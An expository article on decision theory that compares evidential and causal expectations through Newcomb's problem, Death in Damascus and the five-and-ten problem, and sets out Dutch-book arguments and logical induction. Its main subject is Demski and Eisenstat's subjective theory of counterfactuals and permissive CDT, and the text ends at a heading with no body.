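# Subjective counterfactuals and Dutch-book coherence in decision theory

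## Background: two ways to evaluate an action, and what a Dutch book shows

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. The standard method is to estimate, for each action, how well things would go if the agent took it, and then take the action with the highest estimate. Most of the difficulty is in working out what would happen, because an agent that takes one of three options never directly observes what the other two would have brought. Philosophers call claims about what would happen if something were the case counterfactuals, and a theory of choice needs some account of them.

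Between 2018 and 2021, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, two researchers who published this work mainly on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, developed the view that such claims express the agent's own beliefs, and that these beliefs have to be coherent but no further fact makes them correct. Demski's main argument for one coherence requirement is a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered but that together lose whatever happens. Both the view and the argument draw on two older, rival ways to compute what an action is worth and on the tradition of testing beliefs by the bets they would lead someone to accept.

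### Conditional and counterfactual expectations

Suppose an agent has a utility U for each outcome, a number for how much it values that outcome, and a probability P for each claim about the world. The conditional expectation of an action a is the utility the agent expects on learning that it takes a:

edt(a) = E(U | a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | a)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is ordinary conditional probability, P(o and a) divided by P(a). Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest conditional expectation. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic exposition of EDT.

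The counterfactual expectation of a is the utility the agent expects if it were to take a:

cdt(a) = E(U | do(a)) = Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a))

The only change is from "a" to "do(a)", which marks a different kind of supposing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War. If we suppose that the attempt did in fact succeed in 1944, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented Hitler from using the weapons, because we know he never did. If we instead ask what would have happened had the attempt succeeded, the answer is that he would probably have used them and might have won the war. In the first case we add a claim to what we know and adjust the rest to fit, which is what conditional probability captures. In the second we change history at one point and follow the consequences forward.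 This has no simple formula in terms of the agent's ordinary probabilities, because the answer also depends on the laws of nature and on particular facts about the case.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they physically cause. It can be made exact with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the procedure that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes, one finds the node for the agent's action, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the node to *a*, the action being evaluated, and works out the effects downstream. The action's causes keep their old probabilities, and so does everything else those causes produced.

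In his 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses "CDT" more broadly, to mean any rule that ranks actions by counterfactual expectations, whether those counterfactuals are based on physical causation, some kind of logical dependence, or anything else. Causal decision theory is one such rule, and cdt(a) has no definite value until someone specifies which counterfactuals the agent believes.

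### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The two expectations coincide in most everyday choices but differ when an action is evidence about something it does not cause. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the version in Demski's post, one box holds $1. A second, larger box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take only the large box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses. Utility is money, and p is the agent's probability that it will one-box.

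If the agent learns that it one-boxes, it can infer that the predictor foresaw this and that the large box is full, so the conditional expectation edt(one-box) is 10. If it learns that it two-boxes, it can infer that the large box is empty, so edt(two-box) is 1.

Physical counterfactuals hold the contents of the large box fixed while the action varies. Because the predictor is perfect, the agent's probability that the box is full equals its probability that it will one-box, p. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of 10p, and two-boxing has an expected value of 10p + 1. Two-boxing is better by 1 at every p, whereas conditional expectations favor one-boxing by 9.

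The two methods disagree about different actions depending on p. When the agent is nearly sure it will one-box, both methods give one-boxing a value of about 10, but the physical counterfactuals give two-boxing about 11 and the conditional expectation gives it 1. When the agent is nearly sure it will two-box, both methods give two-boxing a value of about 1, but the physical counterfactuals give one-boxing about 0 and the conditional expectation gives it 10. The two expectations therefore agree about an action the agent is confident it will take, so an agent that acts as it expects to gets little evidence about which of them was right.

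Philosophers have argued over the right choice for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box walk away richer. Two-boxers answer that those people were offered more money to begin with. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxers a further argument, about a friend who has seen inside the large box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the large one is empty or full. Since you know her advice before she gives it, the argument concludes that you should follow it. One-boxers reply that practical rationality is about reaching your goals given your beliefs, and that one-boxing is the strategy you expect to leave you with more money.

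Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, produces a different kind of conflict. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and will wait there. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, the prediction is perfect, and the man assigns probability q to going to Aleppo. Conditional on his being in either city, Death is there too, so both conditional expectations are 0. With physical counterfactuals, going to Aleppo has expected value 1 − q, the probability that Death is in Damascus, and staying has expected value q, the probability that Death is in Aleppo.

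In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist has a stable answer, but here, whenever the man leans towards one city, the other looks safer. At q = 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9. As he then leans towards Damascus, its value falls and Aleppo's rises. The two are equal only at q = 0.5, where he gives himself an even chance of survival in either city even though he is certain that he will die wherever he goes.

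| Problem | Action | edt | cdt, physical counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, $1 and $10 | Take the large box only | 10 | 10p |
| Newcomb, $1 and $10 | Take both boxes | 1 | 1 + 10p |
| Death in Damascus | Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 − q |
| Death in Damascus | Stay in Damascus | 0 | q |

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* classifies such cases as "Newcomblike problems", in which your decision can correlate with events outside you that your action does not physically cause.

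### Agents that know their own program

Physical causation is only one reading of "would". Suppose the predictor works by running a copy of the agent's program. It then seems natural to ask what would happen if that program output "one-box". The copy would give the same output, the predictor would fill the large box, and the agent would get $10. If the program output "two-box", the agent would get $1. These are logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. In this problem, they yield the same numbers as the conditional expectations.

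Logical counterfactuals are harder to make sense of than physical ones. A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if "this program outputs two-box" is false, it is false in the same way as 7 + 5 = 13. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main kinds of accounts of counterfactuals, including those based on similarity between possible worlds, conditional probability and causal models. A similarity analysis looks for the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true, but a mathematical falsehood is not true in any possible world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) concludes that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts.

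In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code. If it can work out that it will take the $10, then P(take the $5) = 0, and calculating its expected payoff conditional on taking the $5 requires dividing zero by zero.

An agent that uses proofs in place of probabilities can do worse. Let A be the agent's output and U its payoff. In this simple world, U = A. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". It takes the $5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

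1. Suppose that S is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. In that case A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because "A = 10" is false and in standard logic a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this by the reasoning just given.
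4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. Hence S is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and the proof is valid because the agent leaves the $10. More thinking does not help, since every step is correct. The result depends partly on the agent taking the $5 in response to a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and compares the first ones it finds takes the $10 here. But replacing the world with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse makes the shortest proof spurious again.

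A real agent may never be quite certain what it will do. Its conditional expectations are then defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is malfunctioning, and bad things follow. If it avoids the right path for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path itself.

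Two remedies recur in the literature, and both change what the agent knows about its own action. Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. If the agent's proof system proves only truths, no such proof can exist in it, because finding the proof would make its conclusion false. For an agent with unlimited time to search, the rule also blocks step 1 of the derivation above. "S is provable" no longer implies that the agent takes the $5, since the chicken rule might have made it take the $10. The agent could rule this out only by proving its own system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows it cannot do.

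Forced exploration is a probabilistic analogue of the chicken rule. The agent takes every action with some small fixed probability, so that no conditional expectation involves dividing by zero and the agent gets data on every option. For this to work, the agent must be unable to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat what it learns from exploring as relevant only when it explores, and ignore it the rest of the time. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing forced exploration by having the agent switch to a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

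Even then, the data can mislead. In their example, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not punish a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, either because it was unforeseeable or because there is no point in punishing a one-off. But the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled disposition to steal. The agent wants to know what happens if it chooses an act in the ordinary way, but exploration measures what happens when the act is unpredictable.

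The best-known theories designed for Newcomblike problems presuppose an account of counterfactuals. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, relies on the same kind of dependence. When two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, an agent following either theory reasons that both copies will do the same thing and cooperates, whereas a causal decision theory agent holds the other copy's move fixed and defects. Predicting the other copy's move is easy when the copies are exact, but in general the agent needs to know what else would differ if a given function had a different output, and neither theory gives a general procedure for working this out. Soares and Fallenstein wrote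 in 2015 that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning for deterministic agents did not yet exist. One response is to keep looking for the correct logical counterfactuals. Demski and Eisenstat instead asked which constraints rational counterfactual beliefs must satisfy, much as probability theory constrains ordinary beliefs without dictating them.

### Dutch books and called-off bets

The traditional defence of the probability axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to a claim A and also 0.6 to not-A. She should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is false. If a bookmaker sells her both for $1.20, exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. If her probabilities were 0.4 and 0.4 instead, the bookmaker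 could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a sure loss in both directions only if her probabilities for A and not-A sum to 1.

Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, follows the philosopher Richard Pettigrew in setting out the general form of a Dutch book argument in three premises. The first is that a person with probability p in A may rationally pay pS for a bet that pays S if A is true, and must be willing to pay any lower price. The second is a theorem that beliefs which break a given rule expose their holder to a sure loss. The third is that beliefs which expose their holder to a sure loss are irrational.

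A second kind of bet extends the method to conditional probability. In a called-off bet on B given A, the buyer pays a price c and receives $1 if A and B are both true, nothing if A is true and B false, and her money back if A is false. What should c be? Take someone whose probability for A is 0.5 and whose probability for "A and B" is 0.4, and who nevertheless regards 60 cents as a fair price for the called-off bet. The bookmaker makes three trades with her:

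- He buys the called-off bet from her for 60 cents.
- He sells her a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true, for 40 cents.
- He buys from her a ticket that pays 60 cents if A is true, for 30 cents.

She starts 50 cents up. If A and B are both true, she pays $1.60 and receives $1. If A is true and B is false, she pays 60 cents. If A is false, she refunds 60 cents. In each case she ends 10 cents down. The price that prevents this is P(A and B) divided by P(A), the usual formula for conditional probability, which here gives 80 cents.

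Called-off bets also work for utilities. A ticket that pays U if the agent takes action a, with a refund if it does not, has a fair price of edt(a) before the choice. When P(a) = 0, the agent is certain of a refund and cannot lose money at any price, so the argument does not constrain its expectations for actions it is sure it will not take. A counterfactual expectation is harder to bet on. If the agent one-boxes, a called-off bet on two-boxing is refunded, but no observation can settle a bet on what two-boxing would have brought. Demski's Dutch book therefore needs a way to make an agent act on such expectations with money at stake.

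Dutch book arguments take a hypothetical loss to reveal a fault in someone's beliefs. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes this strategy as judging attitudes by the choices they lead to. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, ties it more closely to logic by counting an agent as incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The bets on A and not-A meet this condition, since they lose money whatever sentence replaces A. On her account, the Dutch book for the probability axioms succeeds, but the one for Reflection, which ties present beliefs to the beliefs one expects to hold later, fails. Her distinction bears on Demski's argument, which also involves bets made at more than one time.

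Someone whose beliefs seem reasonable can also face a sure loss. Lopez-Wild discusses an infinite series of bets, constructed by Vann McGee in 1999, on tosses of a fair coin. In the first bet, you lose £1 on heads and win £3 on tails. In the second, you lose £4 if the first toss is tails, win £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss, and otherwise win or lose nothing. The stakes keep growing. Each bet has an expected gain of £1, yet anyone who takes all of them ends up £1 poorer however the coin falls. Nobody concludes that it is irrational to believe the coin is fair. A guaranteed loss counts against beliefs only when different beliefs would have avoided it, so Lopez-Wild restricts the argument to infinite sets of bets whose expected total equals the limit of the expected totals after finitely many bets.

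The classical standard is too strict for an agent reasoning about its own program, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It would also be sure of the output of its own source code, which brings back the division by zero. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the standard with one that an agent with limited computing power can meet. The agent's probabilities serve as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders may use any strategy that a reasonably fast program (one that runs in polynomial time) can generate. The new standard requires that no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a finite amount.

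So the agent is allowed to lose some money to a clever trader, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of those sentences are true, so a trader who kept selling would gain about 20 cents a share. To satisfy the requirement, the prices must move towards 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of the same idea, makes the general point that some trader can exploit any pattern that an efficient method can identify and that the prices persistently fail to reflect.

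Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the requirement and proved that its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, guarantees little about its probabilities on any particular date, and does not make decisions. Still, it allows an agent to know its own source code and remain unsure what that code will output, and edt(a) has a value for every action the agent is unsure about in this way.

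## Counterfactuals as beliefs rather than facts

Logical induction sets a standard for beliefs about mathematics without specifying which beliefs are right on any particular day. Demski takes the same approach to counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he credits the idea to Eisenstat, who had used a decision problem called Troll Bridge to argue that agents need counterfactual expectations as well as conditional ones. Demski resisted this for a long time because, although suitable logical counterfactuals would solve the problem, nobody could say which ones were correct. He gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think there had to be correct ones. Eisenstat saw counterfactuals as a more general framework than conditional probabilities, which agents needed in order to reproduce reasoning that people find sensible.

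Demski's "subjective theory of counterfactuals" holds that a very broad range of counterfactual beliefs can be rational. The theorist's task is to find the few coherence constraints that separate rational sets of these beliefs from irrational ones. Demski presents this as a work in progress, and he is somewhat less confident in it because he had not yet built a detailed theory.

### The analogy with probability

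Demski's case for the theory is an analogy to probability theory. Someone trying to invent probability theory would have made little progress by looking for the correct probability of rain given every possible body of evidence. Its inventors set that question aside and asked which probabilities are consistent with each other, which leads to rules such as P(not-A) = 1 − P(A). Demski grants that choosing starting beliefs is still an interesting problem and that some choices are better than others, but the axioms do not depend on solving it. He thinks that people looking for the correct procedure for taking logical counterfactuals have made the mistake that the inventors of probability theory avoided.

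The analogy assumes that the search for correct answers has stalled in both cases. This is fair for logical counterfactuals, though a stalled search is weak evidence that no correct answers exist. For physical counterfactuals, people who agree on a causal graph will also agree on what follows from changing one node, so there is less room for subjective choice.

The subjective theory also assumes that useful constraints on counterfactuals exist. Once someone has fixed P(A), P(B | A) and P(B | not-A), the probability axioms determine the probability of every combination of A and B. The theory needs comparably strong constraints on counterfactuals, but the most obvious one is much weaker.

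The analogy between subjective probabilities and subjective counterfactuals is weakest in what the beliefs are about. Two people may assign different probabilities to rain tomorrow, but whether it rains is an objective fact that they can wait to observe. No observation can settle a bet on what an untaken action would have led to, so the traditional defence of the axioms does not carry over directly.

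When a commenter on the post raised this, Demski replied that logical induction already deals with such bets. Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, so a share in one never pays out, and its owner can only sell it at a later market price. A belief about an untaken action could be priced in the same way. The commenter objected that two traders might disagree about such a sentence forever. If the most one will pay is less than the least the other will accept, any price in between could count as the market price. So an agent can hold beliefs about untaken actions as prices, but no later event has to push those prices towards any particular value. A trader who keeps misjudging an untaken action therefore may not lose money, unlike one who keeps misjudging the digits of π.

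### Permissive CDT

To find out how much the obvious constraint achieves by itself, Demski defines permissive CDT. He writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case" and treats it as basic, with no definition in terms of probability, causation or logic. It obeys one axiom:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

A counterfactual whose condition is true must match what actually happens. Any further axioms must leave two-boxing in Newcomb's problem rational. The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation.

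Permissive CDT uses neither the chicken rule nor forced exploration. It doesn't need the chicken rule because C(A|B) can have a probability even when the agent is certain that B is false. Demski leaves out forced exploration because an agent that eventually tries everything would press a button that destroys the world. A permissive CDT agent can still experiment when it thinks the information justifies it.

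Under the axiom, an agent cannot keep believing a counterfactual that its own action has refuted. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem believes that it would get nothing if it took the $10. If it takes the $10 and gets $10, it must give up that belief. But if it takes the $5, the axiom does not constrain its belief about what it would have got by taking the $10. A spurious proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0" no longer forces the agent to leave the $10, since an ordinary conditional does not imply the counterfactual. Permissive CDT therefore allows the agent to expect $10 and take it, but also allows it to expect nothing, take the $5 and never find out that it was wrong.

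A short calculation shows how much freedom is left. C(A|B) cannot be true when B is true and A is false, so its probability is at most P(A and B) + P(not-B). Now suppose that exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not-A|B) is true. Demski considers this assumption but warns that too many such rules could make it impossible to define counterfactuals about a program's own output. With it, the same reasoning applied to not-A gives a lower limit:

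P(A and B) ≤ P(C(A|B)) ≤ P(A and B) + P(not-B)

The distance between the limits is P(not-B). If the agent is certain that it will do B, the limits meet at the conditional probability. If it is nearly certain that it will not do B, the limits are close to 0 and 1.

An agent faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large box, and gives itself probability 0.8 of one-boxing. The predictor is perfect, so the agent gives probability 0 to two-boxing and finding the large box full. Its probability that the large box would be full if it two-boxed can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, which puts the expected value of two-boxing between $1 and $9. The probability that the box would be full if it one-boxed can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, which puts the expected value of one-boxing between $8 and $10.

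| Action | Values the limits allow | Physical counterfactuals | Logical counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | 8 to 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Take both boxes | 1 to 9 | 9 | 1 |

An agent that believes the physical counterfactuals takes both boxes, and an agent that believes the logical counterfactuals takes only one box. Both agents satisfy the axiom. If each somehow ends up taking one box and receives $10, the first can conclude that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, while the second can conclude that it would have got $1.

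Demski believes permissive CDT is wrong. He describes it because he finds it plausible enough to need refuting, and because many people still accept some form of CDT. Eisenstat favoured something like it for a while before Demski's Dutch book changed his mind. Both now want further constraints that bring counterfactual and conditional expectations together, a view Demski calls restrictive CDT.

### Supposing an action as learning it

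Demski also describes an opposite view, the inferential theory of counterfactuals, on which supposing an action means adding it to what one knows and drawing the consequences. A Bayesian agent updates its probabilities as though it had learned that it takes the action. An agent that reasons by proof adds the action to its axioms and checks what it can then prove. Demski regards this view as the core intuition behind EDT.

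The inferential theory and permissive CDT are easy to confuse because both make counterfactuals depend on the agent's beliefs. Under the inferential theory, the agent's ordinary beliefs fully determine its counterfactuals, so an agent that trusts the predictor completely must value two-boxing at 1. Under permissive CDT, two agents can assign the same probability to every ordinary claim about the boxes, the predictor and themselves, yet one can value two-boxing at 1 and the other at 9.

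Demski thinks the inferential theory is probably wrong too. An agent that follows it and proves "if I do this, something bad will happen" must expect something bad from doing it. In Troll Bridge, this leads the agent to avoid a crossing that people think it should make. Demski holds that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones in real situations, as the inferential theory implies, but that the agent should not calculate them by treating the action as information.

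### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor (2020) rejected logical counterfactuals for a different reason. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns that its source code is a program called "A". It believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the same inputs and finds that A outputs X. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a possible world in which A outputs Y. But that world is contradictory, and one can reason about it only so far before reaching the contradiction. Taylor looks for ways to make sense of the robot's choice without such a world.

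Under her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. While deciding, the robot does not know what it will do, so several actions are possible as far as it can tell. It can work out what must follow if it takes each action, and choose the one with the highest guaranteed expected utility.

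The conditionals in this procedure are ordinary logical ones, so they are useful only while the robot is uncertain. Once it has worked out that it takes X, every sentence beginning "if I take Y" is true, whatever comes after. Taylor points out that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another. An observer with more computing power may already know that the robot will take X, so the conditionals that guide the robot are useless to the observer. The robot can also make the mistake described in the five-and-ten problem.

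In the comments on Taylor's post, Demski objected that conditional probabilities would express nonrealism better than logical conditionals. He also proposed that someone is treating a counterfactual as real if it can be true or false independently of whether its condition holds. Suppose a coin has landed heads. The logical conditional "if it landed tails, the agent pays" is automatically true, and the conditional probability of paying given tails is undefined. Neither can vary, so both suit a nonrealist. But if we describe the agent as a function from observations to actions, that function still either returns "pay" for tails or does not. Demski concluded that anyone who uses this description already accepts a fact about what the agent would have done.

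By this test, C(A|B) in permissive CDT is a real counterfactual, since it can be true or false when B is false. The agent therefore treats counterfactuals as facts that it is uncertain about. The theory is subjective in that nothing beyond coherence makes one set of these beliefs correct. Demski made much the same point to Taylor, saying that an agent with basic counterfactual facts of this kind would not be a nonrealist in her sense. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he says that her nonrealism sounds a lot like the subjective theory but also seems to include the inferential theory. This surprised him because he thinks the two theories start from very different intuitions.

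Taylor's second alternative is policy-dependent source code. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible series of observations, and one program cannot produce two different policies. So if the robot had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, its policy would have been different, its code would have been something other than A, and it would not have seen A. On this view, the robot made a mistake in its original question by changing the action while keeping the program fixed. A drawback is that what an agent observes now can depend on what it would do later. Taylor accepts that the physical past would also have to be different. If the robot had different code, its programmers must have written something different, and further back there must have been a difference in the initial conditions, the laws of physics or some random event.

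Demski worried that these changes could dominate the decision. Suppose an agent has learned from many choices between left and right that left always pays $10 and right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world that produced a program that goes right despite that experience. Such a world might be unusual in other ways, and right might pay $100 there. Demski imagined programs with a built-in exception, such as one that goes right if it has had at least ten turns and has gone right on at most a tenth of them. If about a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs offer very high rewards, the agent could go right again whenever it had gone left more than about nine times in ten. He admitted that his account of the agent's reasoning was loose.

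Taylor replied that keeping the program fixed is even stranger, because it means supposing that a program known to pick the best option picks right when left is obviously best. It is easier to suppose that the agent is not really such a program. She added that her approach would probably have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an action as evidence about what sort of agent one is.

Another question is which other program the robot would have had. One commenter proposed a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to do it, but thought many methods of this kind, such as inserting special cases into the code, were "stupid" and could go wrong in Troll Bridge. She also accepted that in general nothing determines the alternative program, although in most decision problems this makes no difference. Where it does, a subjective theorist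 could say that the agent's own counterfactual beliefs determine the program. Taylor preferred policy-dependent source code to nonrealism when she wrote the post, but later said that it worked less well than she had thought.

### Ordinary language and the search for one correct answer

In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski separates linguistic counterfactuals, which people use in conversation, from decision-theoretic ones, which an agent uses to choose. He thinks that studying what people mean by the first kind would not show which counterfactuals an agent should use. He interprets a linguistic counterfactual as a conditional probability from some other point of view. For example, "If it had rained, we would not have come" makes sense as what the speaker would have predicted before the trip. Sometimes the point of view is that of a reasonable third party who does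 not know all the details.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a similar proposal by Ernest Adams, in which how far someone can properly assert "if A were the case, C would be" depends on the probability they gave to C conditional on A before learning that A was false. In conversation, context can supply the point of view. W. V. Quine observed that one could say that Caesar, had he been in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb, which sounds right in a discussion of his brutality, or that he would have used catapults, which sounds right in a discussion of his weapons. An agent choosing an action needs a single value for that action and has no conversation to settle which point of view to take.

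In academic philosophy, Fernandes's *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* draws a similar distinction between the counterfactuals people use to control events and those they use to reason about evidence. She argues that standard accounts in the tradition of David Lewis run into trouble because they use one relation for both purposes.

There might still be one correct set of logical counterfactuals for decisions, but the philosophical literature offers little help in finding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the standard accounts, every counterfactual with an impossible condition is trivially true. One example is "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger." Similarly, if a program in fact outputs one-box, then "if this program output two-box, the agent would get $1" and "if this program output two-box, the agent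 would get $1 million" are both true, so an agent cannot use them to choose. Philosophers who think that some of these counterfactuals are false often add impossible worlds to the theory, but they then have to say which impossible worlds are closest to ours. Some also argue that nearly every rule of counterfactual logic fails for some impossible supposition. This gives Demski a reason to start with very few axioms, though it does not show that a correct set of logical counterfactuals is impossible.

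It is also unclear whether anyone can explain counterfactuals without already using them. Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in 1947. A match that nobody struck would have lit if someone had struck it, but only because there was oxygen and the match was dry. When we suppose that someone strikes the match, we keep those facts and drop the fact that the match stayed unlit. The natural rule is to keep the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but this rule itself uses a counterfactual.

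Chris Leong (2022), another writer on LessWrong, argues more generally in *$1000 USD Prize* that counterfactuals can be understood only from within the counterfactual perspective. He offered the money for the best post engaging with this idea. TailCalled won with *Some Thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, which argues that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, so its results reflect real causal differences, and selection in a causal universe favours agents that reason causally. This may explain why creatures like us use counterfactuals, but explaining what selection favours already requires comparing what different variants would achieve. In a later post, *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong admitted that he had not known how to apply his claim. He had no method for dealing with circular reasoning,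 and evaluating such a method would also require starting from some point of view.

The circularity matters little for stating coherence constraints. Probability theory works without defining probability in other terms, and C(A|B) can be basic in the same way. The constraints are harder to defend without circularity, because a Dutch book argument relies on claims about which bets an agent would accept and what it would lose.

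### Propositions or conditional credences

So far, C(A|B) has been a proposition, which is true or false. A commenter on Demski's post suggested using a conditional credence instead, which can be written P꜀(A|B). This number expresses how strongly the agent expects A on the supposition that B were the case. It describes the agent's attitude, which need not be a judgment about whether some proposition is true.

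Demski replied that he had not drawn a sharp line between the two and was, if anything, leaning towards the commenter's version. He thought the main difference was that propositions can be parts of larger sentences. For example, "If driving had meant missing the party, we would not have driven" contains one counterfactual inside another, and a bare number cannot be nested this way. Propositions also suit logical induction, because its market could trade shares in C(A|B) if someone added it to the language.

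Demski had hoped that the choice would not matter because the probability of the proposition would equal the conditional credence, that is, P(C(A|B)) = P꜀(A|B). The inspiration was Stalnaker's thesis, named after the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which makes the corresponding claim about ordinary conditional probability. It holds that there is some kind of implication, written B → A, whose probability always equals P(A | B). The arrow cannot be the ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever B is false. Philosophers have largely given up the thesis because of a short argument, which Demski sets out in the comments:

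1. By the thesis, P(A | B) = P(B → A).
2. Either A is true or it is not, so P(B → A) = P(B → A | A) · P(A) + P(B → A | not-A) · P(not-A).
3. Apply the thesis to what the agent would believe after learning A, and after learning not-A. The right-hand side becomes P(A | A and B) · P(A) + P(A | B and not-A) · P(not-A).
4. The first conditional probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the total is P(A).

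Hence P(A | B) = P(A), and no claim is ever evidence for any other. This is false for a fair die, where the probability of a six is 1/6, but 1/3 given an even number. The argument requires that A and not-A both be possible given B, and that the thesis hold both before and after the agent learns something new. Some philosophers have tried to block the argument by rejecting its Bayesian steps, but Demski found it "pretty damning overall". He conceded that his own identification of P(C(A|B)) with P꜀(A|B) might be "deranged" too.

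He may have conceded too much. The commenter doubted that anyone could refute the counterfactual version so directly, because people do not agree on what C(A|B) means. The argument also fails at step 3 on most readings of "would". After learning A, an agent is certain of A given B in the ordinary sense, but it need not believe that A would be true if B were. For example, someone who sees an unlit match does not conclude that it would be unlit if struck.

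The difficulty returns if counterfactual probabilities must equal conditional ones, so that P(C(A|B)) = P(A | B) holds for every action B and payoff A, and must still hold whatever the agent learns. C(A|B) then behaves exactly like Stalnaker's arrow, and the argument implies that whenever an action leaves the payoff uncertain, the action makes no difference to the payoff's probability. An advocate of the equality can avoid this by using P꜀(A|B) and giving up the proposition C(A|B). The advocate could instead require the equality only while the agent is choosing, before it learns the payoff, since the agent needs these probabilities to choose.

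Philosophers had developed accounts of this kind of credence long before Demski's post. In work from around 1980, Brian Skyrms based it on objective chance, the kind of probability that physics gives to a radioactive decay. An agent who does not know the chances can average over them:

P꜀(A|B) = Σ P(K) · ch(A | B)

Each K is a hypothesis about the chances, and ch(A | B) is the chance of A given B if that hypothesis is true. If nobody flips a coin, and you think it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, your credence that it would have landed heads if flipped is 0.7. In Newcomb's problem, where the large box is already full or empty, the same calculation gives the physical values of 10p and 10p + 1. On this account, credences about untaken actions are estimates of something objective, so the subjective element is smaller than in Demski's theory.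 The account doesn't help with logical counterfactuals, because a deterministic program has zero chance of producing an output that it does not produce, and chances conditional on that output are undefined.

James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) is closer to Demski's approach. Joyce treats supposing as a general operation that takes an agent's beliefs and an action and returns a new set of probabilities in which the action is certain. On this account, EDT and causal decision theory differ only in the kind of supposing they use. Joyce argues that the causal kind is the right one for choosing, whereas permissive CDT allows any kind that satisfies its axiom.

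## Arguments for agreement from self-knowledge and from learning

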